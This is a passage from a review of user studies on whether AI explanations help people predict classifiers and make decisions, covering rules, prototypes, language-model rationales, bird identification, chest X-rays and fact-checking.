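|---|---|---|
| One more new concept | 6.0 s | 5.9 s |
| One more item in each conclusion | 2.4 s | 1.6 s |
| One more line | 1.2 s | 1.0 s |
| One more repetition of the conditions | 1.9 s | 0.9 s |

The effect of repetition was too small to distinguish from zero. The effects of length were statistically clear in only one of the two settings (the paper's text and table are inconsistent about which). New concepts, meaning combinations of conditions that recur in the rules, had a clear effect in both settings.

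People were 8 to 13 seconds slower when the rules named each such combination and defined it on a separate line than when the rules spelled out the combination each time. Lage and colleagues had expected the opposite. This is evidence against the proposal to invent words for a classifier's concepts, at least for readers who meet the word only once. An expert who uses the word every day might still save time.

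Accuracy hardly changed with any of these features. The researchers had told people to put accuracy before speed, so the difficulty probably slowed them down more than it caused errors. People took about 9 to 21 seconds longer to answer questions about a changed fact than to work out a recommendation, and they made more errors. These are the questions that matter most to someone refused a loan, who wants to know what would have to change.

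### Predicting the classifier

Lage and colleagues gave their readers a complete set of rules. A real explanation covers one decision, and people have to guess how far it applies to others. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested this with 32 students, using one classifier for film reviews and another that predicted whether a person earned over $50,000 a year.

In one test, the students studied 16 examples with the classifier's outputs and predicted its outputs for new inputs. They then repeated the predictions after studying the same examples with explanations. In the other test, they predicted how the classifier would label an altered version of an input, first without an explanation of the original output and then with one. The researchers chose inputs on which the classifier was right half the time, so students who guessed the true category would score only 50%.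 This removes the advantage that let the false muzzle explanation predict the wolf classifier's output for eight out of ten pictures.

They compared LIME, if-then rules, a list of edits that would change the output, and prototypes, as well as all four combined. The prototype method is itself a classifier. It turns an input *x* into a list of numbers *g*(*x*), compares this with the lists *p* of stored examples from each category *c*, and computes

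score(*c*) = maxₖ exp(−‖*g*(*x*) − *p*ₖ‖²)

The predicted category is that of the nearest example, and the explanation shows that example. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after students saw the explanations. The first two result columns and the last two cover the same answers, grouped differently.

| Explanation | Film reviews | Income | New inputs | Altered inputs |
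|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Rules | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototypes | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Edits | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| All combined | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two of the 20 comparisons were statistically significant: LIME on the income data and prototypes on altered inputs. Chance alone would produce about one. The uncertainty was about 8 to 13 points in either direction, so the experiment could easily have missed a useful gain of five points and doesn't show that the other explanations are useless.

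An explanation such as "because of the word *bittersweet*" leaves people unsure whether the word was enough for the label, necessary for it, or both. In one failure, the classifier labelled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and the rule gave the word "bittersweet" as enough for that label. The altered review replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed some other words. The rule may well have been true, but it didn't cover a review without "bittersweet". Only 7 of 13 students correctly predicted that the label would change to negative, and none of the methods improved on what students had managed without explanations.

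The students also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". The combined explanations had some of the highest ratings but did not clearly help. A rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −3 and +5 points, so the ratings were of little use for telling which explanations helped.

These explanations were mostly scores, rules and examples rather than sentences. Hong and Roth's result for sentences is more encouraging, since they found that a language model's self-explanations help people predict its answers. Their models were also far more capable, so the two results don't conflict.

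### Help with answering a question

People usually want an explanation because they have their own decision to make. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan and Marusich (2020) found that people tended to decide better when they saw an AI's prediction, but found no conclusive evidence that an explanation helped further. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of such experiments, reports mixed results.

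Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, tested free-text reasons without showing people the model's answer. Five people answered a question, read a language model's reason and answered again, and the majority answer counted. The researchers sorted the reasons as follows:

- useful, if the answer was wrong before and right afterwards
- not useful, if it was wrong afterwards
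- undecided, if it was right both times

| Questions | Useful | Not useful | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions (StrategyQA) | 17.8% | 35.0% | 47.2% |
| Elementary science (OBQA) | 15.3% | 54.9% | 29.9% |

The low share of useful reasons understates how much they helped, because a reason can't correct an answer that was already right. On the yes/no questions, people were initially wrong on at most 52.8% of the items, so the reasons corrected at least a third of the wrong answers. On the science questions, by the same calculation, they corrected at least a fifth. But the "not useful" group combines reasons that didn't help with reasons that led people to abandon a right answer, which is much worse.

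A false reason could still help readers answer correctly. One question was whether Al Capone could have read works from the Harlem Renaissance. The model wrote that the movement began in the late 1600s, more than two centuries too early, and that Capone was born in 1888. People who believed the false date still reached the right answer. Another text misled readers about whether 50 Cent gets along with the musician Jeffrey Atkins. The correct answer was no, but the text described Atkins as a good friend who had recorded with 50 Cent.

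The models were versions of GPT-3 and T5 that answered only 56% to 67% of the questions correctly. Today's models would do much better. In these experiments, a model's accuracy was not connected to its usefulness to readers, and that may still be true. The most accurate model on the yes/no questions produced the fewest useful reasons and the most useless ones.

Joshi and colleagues also tested whether people could apply the reasons they had read to related questions. Useful reasons helped with these questions too, but reasons in the "not useful" group often led people to change correct answers to wrong ones.

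### Wrong reasons for the right bird

*The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues, 2023) studied bad explanations using an implementation of Hendricks and colleagues' bird-description system. Its 136 participants, 83 of whom qualified as experts on a test, each identified 12 birds. They first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer with either a sentence or three similar pictures as an explanation, and could change their answer. The AI identified half of the birds correctly. An explanation could be wrong even when the AI's answer was right. For example, the text described a cerulean warbler as having a grey head.

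When people were wrong at first and the AI was right, correct explanations helped non-experts more than experts, though the difference was of borderline significance (*p* = 0.05). *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) adds that wrong explanations in this experiment lowered people's accuracy, especially among non-experts.

To measure the damage, Morrison and colleagues compared how often people switched to the AI's correct answer:

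deception = (share who switch with correct explanations) − (share who switch with wrong ones)

"Deception" is a misleading name for this part of their measure. Someone who reads about a grey head and sees a bird without one has a good reason to doubt the AI, so they aren't being gullible if the explanation leads them to ignore correct advice and answer wrongly.

Spitzer, Holstein and Morrison (2025) report that wrong explanations also have a "misinformation effect", harming people's reasoning and their knowledge of how to do a task. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* summarises what appears to be the same experiment, in which people classified architectural styles with the help of text explanations. Wrong explanations made them worse at the task while they worked with the AI, and still worse when they later worked alone. This agrees with Joshi and colleagues' findings on related questions.

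### Clinicians and chest X-rays

In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) had 85 doctors and medical students examine 80 chest X-rays each. An AI suggested one finding per image, such as pneumonia, and was right 70% of the time. Each participant saw 20 images in each of four conditions: no explanation, a heat map of the regions that influenced the classifier, a text explanation, or both. The text generator had learned from radiologists' reports, so it is one of the imitation systems described earlier. Three radiologists rated how much correct information each explanation contained.

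Overall, the four conditions did not differ significantly in how accurately people judged the suggestions, but differences appeared when the researchers separated right advice from wrong advice. When the AI was wrong, people who had only the text were 6.2 points less accurate than people with the heat map, and 7.3 points less accurate than people with both. When the AI was right but the explanation was poor, people with only the text were 6.6 points more accurate than people with the heat map.

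Both results would follow if a text simply makes people more likely to agree with the AI. Participants agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time when it came with a text alone, compared with 63.8% on average in the other conditions. Even 67.3% is slightly below the AI's accuracy of 70%, so the text readers didn't agree too often overall, but they did agree too often when the AI was wrong.

Wrong advice did the most harm when it came with a text explanation that the radiologists had rated as mostly correct. People were then 10.1 points more likely to agree with the advice than when it had no explanation. In one case, the AI wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs and gave a highly rated explanation. A text can describe an image accurately and still support the wrong conclusion. Poor explanations of wrong advice could help people notice the mistake, particularly when the explanations were heat maps.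 A text generator that makes every reason sound sensible would remove this warning.

People did not notice the problem. They ranked the text highest of the four conditions, with the combination a close second and the heat map last. They also estimated that the AI with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the AI with texts, although the same classifier made all the suggestions.

In the experiments on birds and X-rays, an explanation counts as "correct" if it is right about the bird or the patient, whether or not it is faithful to the classifier. If the bird classifier had responded to something grey near the head, a text reporting this could still count as wrong because the species has no grey head. The results therefore show how people respond to factual errors, and are only indirect evidence of how they respond to a faithful report of a strange cue.

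### Looking at the evidence instead

In fact-checking, people can compare an explanation with the documents behind it. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 crowd workers to evaluate an AI's verdicts on eight claims each. Some saw a text explaining the verdict, others saw one explaining how certain the AI was, and a control group saw only the verdict and a numerical certainty score. Everyone could open the two documents the AI had used.

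People overwhelmingly named the documents as the most useful source, whether the AI was right or wrong, certain or uncertain, and with or without an explanation. Those who had an explanation used the documents less often, but turned to them when the explanation seemed insufficient or flawed. They found the explanations helpful mainly when the AI was right or highly confident, which is when they needed help least. People who trusted the AI more used its explanations more, while those who trusted it less relied on the documents, but the experiment doesn't show whether trust was the cause or the effect.

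In an earlier trial, Warren and colleagues asked five people to decide whether each claim was true, with no time limit. The participants often read the documents and ignored the AI and its explanations. The researchers then changed the question to whether to use the AI's prediction or do more research, and added a limit of five minutes per claim. The main results therefore apply to people whom the task pushed towards considering the AI. With enough time and readable evidence, some people may not want an explanation.

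This solution isn't available for every classifier. Someone can read two documents about a claim, but a loan applicant can't check the thousands of past loans from which a network learned that late payment is a good sign.

### Surprising truths and familiar falsehoods

Few of these experiments address whether people reject true reasons that surprise them. Lage and colleagues used aliens in their tasks so that participants would have no expectations. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* cites formal work showing that people's intuitions influence what they learn from an explanation, and concludes that image tasks are less suitable for studying the effect of correctness.

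Chen, Liao, Vaughan and Bansal (2023) studied people's intuitions by having them think aloud as they used an AI's predictions and explanations. According to Morrison and colleagues, Chen's team identified intuitions about the task's outcome, its features, and the limits of AI. Explanations that listed the importance of features led people to rely too much on the AI, while explanations that showed similar examples improved the joint result of person and AI. A plausible reason is that people check a list of features against their own idea of what should matter, so they may accept a wrong prediction if the features look sensible.

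*Help Me Help the AI* (2022), an interview study with users of a bird-identification app, reports the opposite reaction. The explanations marked parts of the bird, and one user objected that "Very few bird species are differentiated based on their feet". The user may be right about birds, but the classifier could still respond to feet. The objection is also one person's comment, not a measured effect.

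In the wolf experiment, by contrast, most of the students accepted the snow as the reason, and trust in the classifier fell. Without their training in machine learning, they might have concluded that the explanation was wrong.

Trust ratings are hard to interpret because trust can fall either when people believe a surprising explanation and lose faith in the classifier, or when they don't believe the explanation. Explanations are often meant to produce the first reaction, but the second means that the explanation has failed. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* reports that incorrect explanations still raised trust in some studies, while nonsensical or inaccurate ones lowered it in others. Perhaps people accept errors that sound sensible and reject those that don't, but the paper's summary doesn't group the studies by how sensible the errors sounded.

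The evidence that people accept familiar falsehoods is stronger. A friendly story about two musicians led Joshi and colleagues' readers to the wrong answer, and the clinicians agreed with wrong advice more often when it came with a credible text. Still, none of these experiments varied both whether a reason was true of the classifier and whether it was familiar. Researchers could do this with the wolf pictures by training one classifier to use the snow and another to use the animal, then giving each reader either the snow text or the muzzle text about one of the classifiers. Each text would be true for one classifier and false for the other. They could then ask readers separately whether they believe the text and whether they trust the classifier.

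### Which presentations help

Example-based explanations have the best experimental support. Prototypes helped Hase and Bansal's students predict a model's output on altered inputs, and Morrison and colleagues found that people followed correct advice from an AI more often when the three similar pictures offered as an explanation showed the bird it had named. Users in *Help Me Help the AI* also tended to prefer prototypes with boxes drawn around parts of their own photo, although they found some of the prototypes ambiguous. But in a study of clinical practitioners that Morrison and colleagues summarise, example-based and feature-based explanations had similar effects on reliance.

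In Kayser and colleagues' study, clinicians were 7.1 points more accurate with a text explanation and a heat map than with text alone when the quality of the explanation matched the quality of the advice. When the two didn't match, the combination seemed to reduce accuracy by 3.9 points compared with no explanation (*p* = 0.06). The combination is safer than text alone, but a hospital can't be sure it will help, because it can't know in advance whether the explanation and the advice will match in quality.

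Cutting the number of factors saves time. *Multi-Value Rule Sets* (2017) describes a survey in which undergraduates on a machine-learning course took less than half as long to use compact sets of rules as they took with two longer kinds. It is less clear whether shorter explanations improve judgement. Lage and colleagues cite a study of clinical decision support in which very detailed explanations increased trust but led to over-reliance, while giving short explanations or none prevented over-reliance but lowered trust. In another study they cite, completeness was important for understanding how a system worked. For the refused loan, naming the three largest factors and giving the rest on request would probably be better than listing all nine, but Forrest and colleagues did not test this.

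The results for stated uncertainty depend on what the words convey. Morrison and colleagues added "definitely" and "clearly" to some explanations and "might be" and "appears to be" to others, and found no effect on how often people switched to correct advice. The researchers chose the words themselves, so the words gave no information about how sure the AI was, and people lost nothing by ignoring them. Warren and colleagues review research in which opening an answer with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but..." reduced over-reliance on language models. Warren and colleagues' own uncertainty texts also describe which passages in the documents agree or conflict and how this affects the AI's certainty, which gives people something to check.

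Contrast is a promising way to make a reason clearer, but it has less direct evidence behind it. Warren and colleagues cite work suggesting that people think more critically when an explanation points out inconsistencies with the model's output. They also describe a proposal to present the evidence for and against each possible outcome instead of a single recommendation. For the husky on snow, such a text might say that the light ground favours "Wolf" and that nothing the classifier uses favours "Husky", which makes it easier to notice that the animal itself is missing from the reasons.

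Another suggestion is to have people decide before they see the AI's answer, so that they think about the case for themselves. *Explain To Decide* warns that this order can anchor people to their first answer and make them engage less with the AI. Morrison and colleagues used this order, so their participants may have changed their minds less often than people who see the AI's answer from the start.
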